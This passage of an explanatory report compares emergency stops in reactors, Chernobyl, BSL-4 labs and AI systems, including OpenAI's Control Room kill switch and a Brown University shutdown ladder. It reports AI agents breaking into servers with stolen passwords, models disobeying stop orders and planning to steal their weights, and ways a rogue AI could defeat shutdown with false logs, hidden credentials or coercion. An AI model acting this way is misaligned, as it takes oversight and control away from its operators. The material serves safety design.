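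Engineers have made independent failures very unlikely in reactors, so nearly all of the remaining risk that a trip system will fail comes from common causes. An NRC study of reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox attributes more than 99% of the trip systems' unavailability to common causes, though the total is only about one failure in a million demands. NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*, a similar study of another manufacturer's plants, found few significant common-cause events between 1984 and 1995. Common-cause failures of the circuit breakers contributed less than 10%, although breakers were the dominant contributor in most earlier estimates.

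Testing twice as often halves the common-cause part, to 0.0005 in the example, which adding channels would not do. Plants can also use two different technologies side by side, so that one fault is less likely to affect both. Using different technologies matters especially for software, because every copy of a program has the same errors. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, describes the concern that a single software fault could disable several trains that use the same components. Similarly, if two AI monitors are built on the same model, a dangerous run that one misses is likely to get past the other. Multiplying their error rates would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that both miss it.

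### Who or what should start the stop

A trip has to be automatic if harm would occur before a person could notice the danger, decide what to do and act. For British nuclear plants, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* calls for safety systems to start automatically if a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes. Pressing a button takes seconds, so most of that time is presumably for working out what has gone wrong.

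By this measure, the July break-in at Hugging Face was slow. OpenAI's replay suggests that a warning would have come early enough to give people plenty of time to act, so speed is a weak argument for an automatic stop in that case. The June 27 decision to let a run continue is a better argument. Other incidents could be much faster, since an agent can use a stolen password seconds after finding it.

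People are also less reliable than most equipment. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred, but no lower.

An operator's effect on reliability depends on whether they back up the automatic trip or have to approve it. Suppose the automatic trip fails on 1% of demands and the operator fails on 10%, independently. If the operator can start the trip when the equipment does not, a danger goes unanswered only when both fail, which happens on 0.1% of demands, a tenth of the rate for the automatic trip alone. If the equipment has to wait for the operator's approval, a failure by either prevents the shutdown, which happens on about 11% of demands, 11 times the rate for the automatic trip alone.

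Evidence from reactors supports giving people the backup role. When the NRC study allowed for operators who could scram the reactor by hand, the trip system's unavailability fell by 99% in the design at Oconee, in South Carolina, but by only 48% in the one at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. The study assumed that operators would fail one time in a hundred, which is HSE's best case. The results probably differ because different parts fail in each design. A manual switch gets around a failed sensor but cannot help if the rods are stuck. Operators can also respond to dangers that nobody thought of when setting the automatic limits, and AI research may have many of these.

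Requiring a gatekeeper's approval works like two-out-of-two voting, in that it causes few needless stops but misses more emergencies. That can be a sensible trade if a stop would cut off every customer of an AI company or would itself put people at risk. It makes little sense for a single test run that costs $20,000 to halt. A company could therefore let its monitors stop single runs automatically and require a person's approval for the widest stops, provided there is time to ask.

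A timer can make the approval step safer. The equipment announces a stop and carries it out after a few minutes unless somebody objects. OpenAI similarly plans to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. This approach works if the engineer is asleep, but not if the engineer answers and wrongly says that all is well.

Operators may also switch off the protection. At Chernobyl, they could disable certain safety systems and bypass automatic trips by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the operating procedures sometimes allowed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group wrote in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, that people at the plant treated this "rather lightly". Before the accident, the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked, though the agency does not believe this affected the accident. The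 operators eventually used the emergency shutdown, which may have destroyed the reactor.

### The emergency button at Chernobyl

Early on April 26, 1986, the staff of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could power some of the cooling pumps while it slowed down. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. During the preparations, its output had dropped to 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to about 200 because a build-up of xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was slowing the reaction. To compensate, they had withdrawn almost all the control rods.

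The test began at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button on the foreman's instructions, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Three seconds later, signals showed that the power was rising dangerously fast. An operating log entry at 01:24 records that there were severe shocks and that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

The rods had a design fault. Below the part that absorbed neutrons, each had a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water and sped up the chain reaction in the lower part of the core before the absorbing part arrived. The IAEA report calls this a "positive scram".

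The rods were also slow because they moved through narrow channels full of water. They took 18 seconds to insert fully into the seven-metre-high core. At a constant speed, they would have moved about 1.2 metres in the three seconds between the button press and the power signals, almost exactly the depth of the water below the graphite. The increased power then produced more steam, which, in the reactor's condition at the time, increased the power further.

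This fits the idea that the button set off the explosion, but does not prove it. The turbine had been slowing for 36 seconds by then, and the pumps it powered were delivering less water, which would also have produced steam. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives both explanations. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, drew attention to the three-second interval in a reply to INSAG-7 that Nuclear Engineering International published. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, since a Soviet court had sent him to prison for the accident. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, a page on the Chornobyl plant's own website, calls the rod effect a trigger. The IAEA considers the movement of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but adds that the exact trigger matters less than the existence of a fault that could have caused the disaster.

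According to the Chornobyl NPP page, commissioning tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Unit 4 itself had revealed the fault in December 1983, more than two years before the accident. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes to the rods, but did not make them, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he had recommended. The IAEA attributes this to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but almost all of them occurred on the night of the accident.

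The operating rules made the problem worse. They required operators to shut the reactor down if its reactivity margin, roughly the equivalent number of control rods still in the core, fell below 15, but an emergency shutdown at a low margin could briefly raise the power. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that there was no warning of this in the reactor's documents. Operators also could not easily check the margin, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

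An automatic trip would probably not have saved the Chernobyl reactor. Operators had blocked a trip that would have acted when the turbine stopped. The first international report, in 1986, said that this trip would have prevented the accident. The IAEA withdrew that judgement in 1992 because of the fault in the control rods, and concluded that the trip might only have destroyed the reactor a little earlier. Even with better sensors, better voting logic or a quicker operator, the shutdown would have relied on the same faulty rods.

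After the accident, engineers changed the rods, made the scram faster and added fixed absorbers to the remaining reactors of this type. They also added a display of the reactivity margin to the control rooms and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. Chernobyl also shows why engineers need to test a shutdown from bad starting conditions. Somebody is most likely to press the button after several things have gone wrong, and a button that works during normal operation may not work then.

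### Immediate and staged stops

Stopping a system can also harm whatever depends on it. The test at Chernobyl concerned this problem, since a reactor's pumps need electricity and the plant stops generating it when its turbines stop. An AI company may face a similar problem because its monitoring is increasingly done by AI models that review the work of other models. If an emergency stop shut down the reviewers but missed a few agents, the company would no longer see what those agents were doing.

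Shutting down a model can also create danger when customers depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor should see first, switching it off stops any bad decisions at once but leaves the waiting patients in no particular order. Switching off an agent while it is moving patients' records between two databases could leave some records in neither.

A process has a safe state if people could stop it and walk away without the danger growing. An immediate trip is suitable for such a process. If the danger would grow, the process needs a staged stop, in which people or backup systems take over each essential function in a planned sequence before the main system stops performing it.

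| Process | What an immediate stop leaves behind | Suitable stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ye's pipeline | Pressure that the pipe before the valves can withstand | Immediate |
| AI evaluation in a sandbox | Saved files, and anything that has already left the sandbox | Immediate, followed by a search for what has left |
| Nuclear reactor | Decay heat | Immediate scram, with cooling that continues afterwards |
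| Work in a BSL-4 suite | Open vials and people who still have to disinfect their suits | Staged, with the fans running throughout |
| AI agent changing a hospital's records | Half-finished changes | Staged: refuse new tasks, complete or reverse the current one, then stop |
| AI model that a hospital relies on | Patients without a service | Staged: hand over to staff, then stop |

Most AI research is like the pipeline, because nobody's safety depends on an evaluation run continuing, and a company can usually repeat a run that it stopped by mistake. This makes the hesitation on June 27 harder to defend than that of an operator whose plant might be damaged by a sudden stop. Stopping a model can do more harm once customers use it for essential work, and a company that has only stopped its own experiments may not notice this difference until it has to shut down a model that customers depend on.

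A misbehaving AI system can go on acting during a staged stop while people arrange the handover, so the first stage should take away its ability to act. The hospital could block the model from changing records or sending instructions while staff continue to read the list it has already produced. Each stage also needs a time limit, after which the system shuts down even if the handover is incomplete. How short that limit can be depends largely on whether staff have practised working without the system.

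## What an AI kill switch can switch off

People describe several different acts as switching an AI off. Staff can block a model from changing records, end a single session, revoke the passwords and keys that an agent uses, refuse its inference requests, stop the job it belongs to, or cut its network connection or power. All of these are kill switches in the broad sense, but they differ in who can use them, how long they take and what they leave running.

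Suppose an agent in a hacking evaluation has stolen a password to another company's server and started a script that copies files from it. If the researcher ends the session, the agent stops, but the script may keep copying. If the other company revokes the password, the agent can no longer log in with it, but the agent is still running and may have other passwords. Stopping the whole job ends the agent, and also ends the script if it runs on the job's own machines. Cutting the network stops the copying, whatever started it, but leaves the model running without an outside connection. Cutting the power stops everything on the same supply, including other people's work.

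| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | The user or a monitor | Seconds | Other sessions, and programs the agent has started |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes, though some stay valid until they expire | The agent, with any credentials nobody knows about |
| Refuse inference | The company running the model | Up to 35 seconds in OpenAI's research clusters | The job's own code |
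| Stop a workload | Research or infrastructure staff | Minutes with a good list of jobs, hours without one | Other jobs that use the same model |
| Cut the network | The company, the data centre or internet providers | Minutes on the company's own network, longer if outside firms have to act | The model, on its own machines |
| Cut the power | The data centre or the electricity company | Seconds for one machine, about three hours at a burning data centre in 2021 | Machines on backup power, and copies elsewhere |

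Most of these times are rough estimates, and they depend on whether staff know what to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI had to find its agents' administrator accounts before it could delete them. Ending one session would have made little difference because other agents were using the same openings.

Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop an agent, but it erases whatever a machine holds only in its working memory, which may include the best evidence of what the agent was doing. Cutting the network usually preserves that evidence and protects outsiders just as well, so it is often the better first step if the agent can do no harm inside the facility.

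### One stopped job in OpenAI's Control Room

The kill switch OpenAI announced on November 9, 2026 works at the inference layer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and can stop every research job that uses inference, whether for training, evaluation or data processing. The system has three parts, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). The workload is the job's code, which researchers write and run. The inference engine runs the model on specialised chips. The Control Room service keeps the list of jobs and controls which of them may continue.

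A job that somebody stops goes through these steps:

1. A researcher starts an evaluation. Its code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case and receives a job identifier.
2. The code requests output from an inference engine and attaches the identifier.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue, runs the model and returns the output. The job repeats the second and third steps as long as the agent is working.
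4. A monitor detects a problem. The monitor or a person instructs Control Room to stop the job, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The code is still running and requests the agent's next step. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

Once the order is given, the shutdown does not depend on the research code doing anything. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI chose this design because research code is decentralised and changes often, which makes it a poor place for a critical protection, while all of it depends on a much smaller number of uniform inference engines. Stopping a job's identifier cuts off its access to every model it uses.

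The disadvantage is that the job's code keeps running. It can't get any more output from the model, but it can still carry out instructions the model has already given. In the example of the stolen password, Control Room would stop the agent but might leave the script copying files. Staff would still have to end the job or cut its network connection, but they could do so without an agent working against them.

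### The 35-second delay

OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop it, and attributes the delay to cached permissions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. Checking permission afresh for every request would create a lot of traffic, so an engine presumably stores a recent permission and reuses it briefly. If Control Room stops the job in the meantime, the stored permission remains valid until it expires.

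If that accounts for the whole delay, a permission lasts 35 seconds, and a stop that comes at a random moment will find it about half used. A job on one engine would therefore stop after 17.5 seconds on average. A job spread over n engines, each with its own stored permission, stops completely only when the last of them expires, which takes on average

n / (n + 1) × 35 seconds.

For ten engines, that is about 32 seconds. Large jobs will therefore usually take close to the maximum time to stop, and the only way to stop them sooner is to make permissions expire faster. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

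At the average pace of the July break-in, agents would take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, and would have taken about 900 in the five and a half hours between the July 19 alarm and the first stopped runs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes clear that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. Control Room would have made it faster to find the right runs and end them, but it would not have made anybody decide sooner.

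OpenAI is addressing slow decisions by letting a monitoring system trigger a shutdown. Axios quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article by the Russian news outlet The Insider, reports that a second model already watches the training of every frontier model and can instruct Control Room to stop it.

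### When the switch itself fails

If a fault or an attack takes Control Room down, the engines reject every request until it returns. The system therefore fails closed, like a valve that a spring shuts when the air supply fails. The Insider reports that the rule already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

If the engines fail closed, every outage of Control Room causes a spurious trip of all the research that depends on it. If the service worked 99.9% of the time, research would stop for almost nine hours a year. If the engines instead kept answering during an outage, the company would be without the switch for the same nine hours, and anyone who wanted to disable the switch would have a reason to attack the service. Failing closed is the better choice for research, but it would be harder to justify for a model that hospitals rely on.

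Refusing requests during an outage does not help if Control Room is working and wrongly grants permission, or if somebody runs a model on an engine that never checks for permission. The Insider reports that OpenAI continuously searches for models running outside the system. The company has reason to search, since its staff overlooked a saved version of the implicated model in July.

Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Raj, the systems that serve ChatGPT and other products are more centralised and already have their own means of taking a model down. That is plausible, because a company that serves a few models through a few channels knows where they are running. But OpenAI gives no comparable time limit for shutting down a product, and the main difficulty there is the effect on customers.

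All the performance figures come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results and no count of how often staff or monitors have used the system or how many of those stops were mistakes. The approved safety case behind each agent's job may also provide little assurance yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and calls it an "aspirational north star" for AI. In an emergency, the job identifier is probably more useful than the safety case, because responders can use it to see which jobs exist.

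Control Room's best feature is that it sits outside the model, which cannot disobey once the engine stops running it. Supporters of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act want to make US companies embed a switch in their AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill. Mint's *Dodgy aides* reports that several models have disobeyed instructions to stop in tests, so a switch that relies on such instructions would be a poor one.

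The engine is still software, and its protection assumes that the hardware underneath works as it should. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports a conference talk in which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, objected to this assumption. He said of current safety software, "It assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." Ho wants real-time kill switches built into AI clusters, along with sensors that report abnormal behaviour and protected paths for running code on the chips. A hardware switch would also be less likely than a software one to fail for the same reason as Control Room.

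### Measures short of a shutdown

A company that can only leave a model on or switch it off will hesitate to switch it off. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, proposed intermediate measures for models already in public use. A developer could block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, remove a capability such as web browsing, or forbid certain uses. The most extreme option is to withdraw the model altogether.

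Much of their advice concerns preparation. They recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, have a dedicated team plan corrections, and agree with business customers beforehand that corrections may happen. For example, if a hospital's contract allows the developer to remove a feature overnight, the hospital has a reason to plan for the removal and the developer has one less reason to delay it.

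The paper predates agents that break into other companies' servers, and some of its measures assume that the danger comes from a user. Blocking a user does not stop an agent that misbehaves in the developer's own research cluster, but removing a capability, such as internet access, still works there. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after a pause in September, with the models disconnected from the internet.

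An intermediate measure changes the arithmetic of when to act. The example in the section on alarms had a $2 million stop and a possible harm of $200 million, which put the action threshold at about 1%. Now suppose staff can also slow the model down at a cost of $100,000, and that this prevents 60% of the harm. With c for the cost of the slowdown and f for the share of harm it prevents, slowing the model is better than doing nothing when

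p > c / (c + f × H),

which is about 0.08%. A full stop costs $1.9 million more than the slowdown and prevents the remaining $80 million of harm, so it is the better choice only when p exceeds 1.9 / (1.9 + 80), or 2.3%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Best choice with only a full stop | Best choice with a slowdown as well |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08% | Carry on | Carry on |
| 0.08% to 1% | Carry on | Slow the model |
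| 1% to 2.3% | Stop | Slow the model |
| Above 2.3% | Stop | Stop |

The slowdown lets staff act more than ten times earlier, but it also leads them to wait longer before a full stop. The wait is reasonable if the slowdown works as well as they think. If it prevents only 10% of the harm, the full stop should still come at about 1%, and staff who trust the slowdown will leave a dangerous model running too long.

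Slowing an agent down helps most when the harm takes many actions. An agent that has to try thousands of ways into a system does much less damage at a tenth of the speed. One that already has the right password may need only a single action, so a speed limit will hardly matter. For such an agent, the better intermediate measure is to remove its network access or its tools.

### Copies that the developer does not control

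An AI that runs across many machines has no single plug to pull, but this matters less if one company controls them all. An agent may act on a server in another country, but it needs a new response from its model for every step, and the model may be running in its developer's own cluster. During the July break-in, the agents reached far outside OpenAI's network, but the company still controlled the systems running their models. If it had cut off the agents' access to those models, they would have stopped wherever they were acting, apart from any programs they had left running.

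The objection is much stronger once other people hold copies. A developer may license its model to another firm, which runs it on machines the developer cannot reach, or publish the weights for anyone to download, as developers of open-weight models do. O'Brien and his co-authors say their framework does not cover open-weight models, because a developer cannot enforce restrictions on copies that others run. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one, but those who most want the dangerous version are the least likely to delete it.

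If many copies of an AI were causing harm at once, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. The pulse and the internet shutdown would disable much of what people were trying to protect.

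Other critics doubt that faster switches would help much even where they work. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes quicker ways to shut down servers or data centres as perhaps "a minor palliative" against a very rapid gain in AI capability, because people might not notice the gain until too late. That is a fair criticism of relying on the switch alone, but it applies less to ordinary incidents such as July's, in which the agents left plenty of signs and saving minutes was useful.

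Companies may also be unwilling to shut their AI down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI runs in corporate data centres and that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue. It says that companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. The decision on June 27 to let a run continue fits this account, but OpenAI's later pauses do not. Those pauses came after serious incidents, however, and pausing research does not cut off income from existing products.

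### The six rungs of the Brown University ladder

If a company would not or could not stop its AI system, a government might want to. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most expensive.

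| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
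| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, or the data centre | Many private firms have to act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect it from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

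The paper illustrates the ladder with an invented case. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The first rung fails because the agent feeds the firm false logs. The second fails because it creates so many new credentials that nobody has a full list. The third fails because the developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

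The case is deliberately moderate because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe, but would probably feel bound by them here. The agent also has to be running somewhere identifiable. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order.

They give four reasons why the upper rungs might all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act or unable to, the system may have turned its operators' credentials and monitoring against them, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause several of these problems at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. Like duplicated sensors, the rungs can therefore all fail from a single cause. If each of the first five rungs failed independently one time in ten, all five would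 fail once in 100,000 emergencies. If the system could defeat all five by the same means in one emergency in fifty, they would all fail about 2,000 times as often.

A power cut addresses some of the four reasons better than others. It can work when a developer refuses to act or has lost access to its own system. But a government will not order a power cut until it agrees that there is an emergency, and false logs delay that agreement at every stage of escalation, including the last.

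### Why cutting the power is slow

The law is one cause of delay. If private firms do not act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown, according to Colgan and colleagues, who describe cutting grid power as at best a weak backstop. A court could order an unwilling data centre operator to switch off, but it would need time to hear the case. Even if the order came within a day, which would be fast, an agent working at the pace of the July break-in could take about 3,900 actions first. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals would not solve this because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

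Officials would also have to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a running model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training clusters. In a colocation building, disconnecting the power would also cut off tenants who had nothing to do with the agent.

Even a lawful order to cut power to the right building might not stop its computers at first. When the grid fails, batteries carry the machines until diesel generators start, and the generators commonly have enough fuel for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. To stop a site completely, somebody would also have to shut off the generators and batteries, which means getting the operator's help or forcing a way in. But officials would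 have turned to the electricity company because the operator was not helping. The alternative is to block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out.

Cutting the power can be slow even when everyone agrees to it. In March 2021, a fire destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to OVHcloud, a French hosting company. The local Bas-Rhin fire service reported that crews found electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the power room. The site had no general electricity cut-off, and disconnecting the supply took about three hours, even though the owner wanted the power off, the building's location was obvious and no court had to approve anything.

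A single cut-off switch outside the building would have helped the crews at the Strasbourg fire. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, but operators tend to dislike it because pressing it by mistake shuts down every customer's equipment in the room. Strasbourg is only one case, and a burning power room is harder to disconnect than an intact one. Still, any plan that ends with cutting the power should name the people who can isolate the generators and batteries as well as the grid, and they should have timed how long it takes.

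## Locked doors, sealed rooms and the people inside

Cutting the power to a building unlocks some doors and leaves others locked, and an airtight door may lose its seal. Designers have to decide in advance how every door will work from both sides, because a lock that keeps thieves away from a virus store can also trap a worker inside or block a rescuer.

### How a room seals itself

In a BSL-4 suite, the air pressure drops at each step from the outer changing room to the laboratory. If the fans can no longer maintain these differences, according to Boston University's *BSL-4 Biosafety Manual* (2014), the control system shuts down the ventilation, sets off alarms and closes the bubble-tight dampers, which are airtight flaps in the air ducts. The suite then loses the inward airflow that helps hold the virus in, but its ducts are sealed.

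Some of the suite's doors have an inflatable seal and a magnetic lock, in which an electromagnet grips a steel plate to hold the door shut. If the first door of an airlock fails to close properly, the interlock keeps the second from opening. This protects the corridor but can trap anyone between the two doors.

Selected doors therefore have an emergency override. At Boston University, a worker lifts a cover and holds down a button, which deflates the gasket and releases the magnet. Using the override also sets off an alarm so that someone comes to investigate.

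Even a small difference in air pressure between the two sides of a door can leave a worker unable to open it or hold it shut. A difference of 250 pascals, about 0.25% of atmospheric pressure, pushes on a two-square-metre door with a force equal to the weight of 50 kilograms.

Some fire protection also depends on sealing a room. A total-flooding system fills the room with gas, often carbon dioxide, until the fire goes out. The gas has to stay in the room to work, so anyone still inside is sealed in with it.

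### Fail-safe and fail-secure doors

When power or the control signal is lost, a fail-safe door unlocks and a fail-secure door stays locked from the outside. "Safe" here refers to people, but a fail-safe door on a virus store would let anybody in during a power cut. Magnetic locks are fail-safe because the magnet grips only while current flows. In a typical fail-secure lock, a spring holds the bolt in place and electricity withdraws it.

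Fail-safe and fail-secure doors can work the same way for people inside. A fail-secure door can have a handle or a panic bar (a horizontal bar that opens the door when someone pushes it), and either can pull back the bolt without electricity.

| Door during a power cut | From outside | From inside | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Opens | Opens | Exits from rooms whose contents nobody needs to guard |
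| Fail-secure, with a mechanical release inside | Stays locked | Opens | Virus stores and server rooms |
| Fail-secure, with no mechanical release inside | Stays locked | Stays locked | Cabinets too small for a person to enter |

*Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, says employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times "without keys, tools, or special knowledge". The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also forbids any device or alarm on the door that could restrict an emergency exit if it failed. A laboratory may not lock its exits from the inside, however dangerous its contents. Only mental, penal and correctional facilities may do so, and only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan to get the occupants out.

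At the Denver research building of Johns-Manville, a manufacturer of building materials, staff had to press an electronic device before the panic bar would work. OSHA (1981) told the company that this violated the intent of the rule, because people in a smoke-filled room might not find the device. OSHA did not object to a relay that alerts a security guard when someone uses the door. Under this reading, a facility may record who leaves but may not make them take an extra step first.

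The Life Safety Code (NFPA 101) is more permissive about electric locks. It is a model code from the National Fire Protection Association that many US states and cities have adopted. In some buildings it allows a door to stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes on it, or 30 seconds if the local authority agrees, as long as the door unlocks at once when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. Where a sensor unlocks the door as people approach, the code generally requires a button nearby as well. The button must cut the current to the lock without going through the electronics, so that it still works if the software has crashed.

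BSL-4 doors do not fit these rules well. Boston University's covered button, which a worker has to hold down, resembles the device OSHA objected to in 1981, although the university provides it for when the normal release has failed and trains the people who go in. A door that opened at a push would be easier to escape through, but someone could break the seal by stumbling against it. GAO found in 2009 that the United States had no building codes specifically for high-containment laboratories. General codes apply, and local officials interpret them differently, so how a laboratory balances containment against easy escape may depend on where it is as well as on which virus it handles.

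### Leaving a BSL-4 suite in an emergency

The US biosafety manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory and calls for laboratories to assess the risks of their own work. At BSL-4, staff should enter and leave through the changing and shower rooms except in an emergency. The manual therefore permits leaving without full decontamination when a life is at stake, but each laboratory has to decide when that applies.

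When a fire alarm sounds in Boston University's laboratory suite, staff secure their infectious material, prepare to leave by the normal route and check a screen for instructions. They can presumably delay leaving because their suits supply them with clean air, so smoke threatens them less than it would threaten office workers. CDC inspectors check that the air supply has spare compressors and alarms for failures. Each sprinkler head in the suite releases a fine water mist once the temperature around it passes 68°C.

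The normal way out of the laboratory is through a chemical shower, which runs for seven minutes, with three minutes of disinfectant and four of rinsing. The sequence starts when the door between the laboratory and the shower closes. Boston University has six such showers. If each holds four people, 24 could leave in a single cycle, but eight people who all went to the nearest shower would need two cycles, or 14 minutes. If a shower fails, the people in it can start a deluge of disinfectant by hand.

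A collapsed worker is harder to help. Boston University asks staff to work in pairs in case of a medical emergency, and it trains everyone in first aid and resuscitation. A colleague can press an alert button, and control centre staff then check the cameras and coordinate help. But someone still has to drag a person in an inflated suit to the shower. If the patient is not breathing, brain damage may begin before the seven-minute shower ends.

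The rescuers have to compare two risks. Let d be the extra chance that the patient dies if they wait for the full shower, r the chance that skipping it infects someone outside, and k the number of deaths to expect if it does. Skipping the shower costs fewer lives when

d > r × k.

Ebola virus spreads mainly through contact with body fluids and has killed about half of those infected in past outbreaks. If the people receiving the patient wear protective clothing and doctors isolate anyone who falls ill, r might be one in a thousand and k about 0.5. Going straight out would then be right if waiting added more than a 0.05% risk of death. For an airborne virus expected to kill 100 people if it escaped, the same r would give a threshold of 10%. At 1,000 expected deaths the threshold would reach 100%, and no danger to one patient could justify skipping the shower.

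These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones while helping an unconscious colleague. That is a reason to settle the answer for each virus beforehand, and to have an option between a full shower and none. Leaving after the disinfectant but before the rinse would save four of the seven minutes and probably reduce containment only slightly, because the chemical stays on the suit. Whoever opened the suit would need protection from the chemical.

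CDC had to improvise an exit of this kind in 2011. A worker was feeding animals in a laboratory for dangerous strains of bird flu, one level below BSL-4, when a contractor closed the wrong water valve and cut off the shower. According to the Dayton Daily News' *Newly disclosed CDC biolab failures 'like a screenplay for a disaster movie'*, which carries a USA Today investigation of the agency's records, she took off her protective equipment and put on a clean protective suit. A colleague then escorted her through a service tunnel to another laboratory, where she showered. CDC considered the risk of exposure low and did not require a medical evaluation. The clean suit served as a temporary barrier on the way, and a laboratory can prepare for this cheaply by keeping spare suits near the exit.

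### When the seal and the exit fail together

In February 2009, four CDC scientists leaving a new BSL-4 laboratory in Atlanta stepped into the chemical shower, and it would not start. The gasket around the door to the changing room deflated until they could see light through the gap. They held the door shut and started the emergency deluge. Then the opposite door, which led back into the laboratory, repeatedly burst open with more force than they could resist. By then, pressure alarms were flashing. They called for help, and building engineers operated the shower manually so that the scientists could leave.

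Dayton Daily News reports that CDC traced all of this to a software error, which it fixed the same day. The agency later added alarms to alert its engineers to such a malfunction. The leak at the outer door may have contributed to the inner door's failure, since air entering from the changing room would have raised the pressure in the shower above that of the laboratory.

CDC said there had never been any risk, and for that day it was probably right. Nobody had yet worked with live viruses in the laboratory, although the team had just finished an inventory of a freezer that probably contained frozen samples of Ebola and smallpox. Steve Monroe, the head of laboratory safety, added that the risk would have been "exceedingly small" even if such work had been under way, because staff had a protocol for the malfunction and carried it out quickly. The scientists got out safely and had been able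 to start the deluge. But Monroe's argument depends on the remaining protections working, and the pressure alarms suggest that the inward airflow may also have been unreliable. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, called the event a major incident. Emails show that some CDC staff wanted to avoid reporting it to the agency's own regulators, who eventually learned of it.

The software error was a common-cause failure because it disabled the shower, one door's seal and the other door's latch. Separate controls for each would have left the scientists with at least one working door. A hand valve and a mechanical release inside the shower would have let them finish without the engineers. However, a manual release also lets someone break the seal by mistake or on purpose. A laboratory can limit this risk by covering the release and fitting an alarm that sounds when somebody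 uses it, as Boston University does, but these measures cannot reverse a leak.

### A door that opened by itself and an override that was backwards

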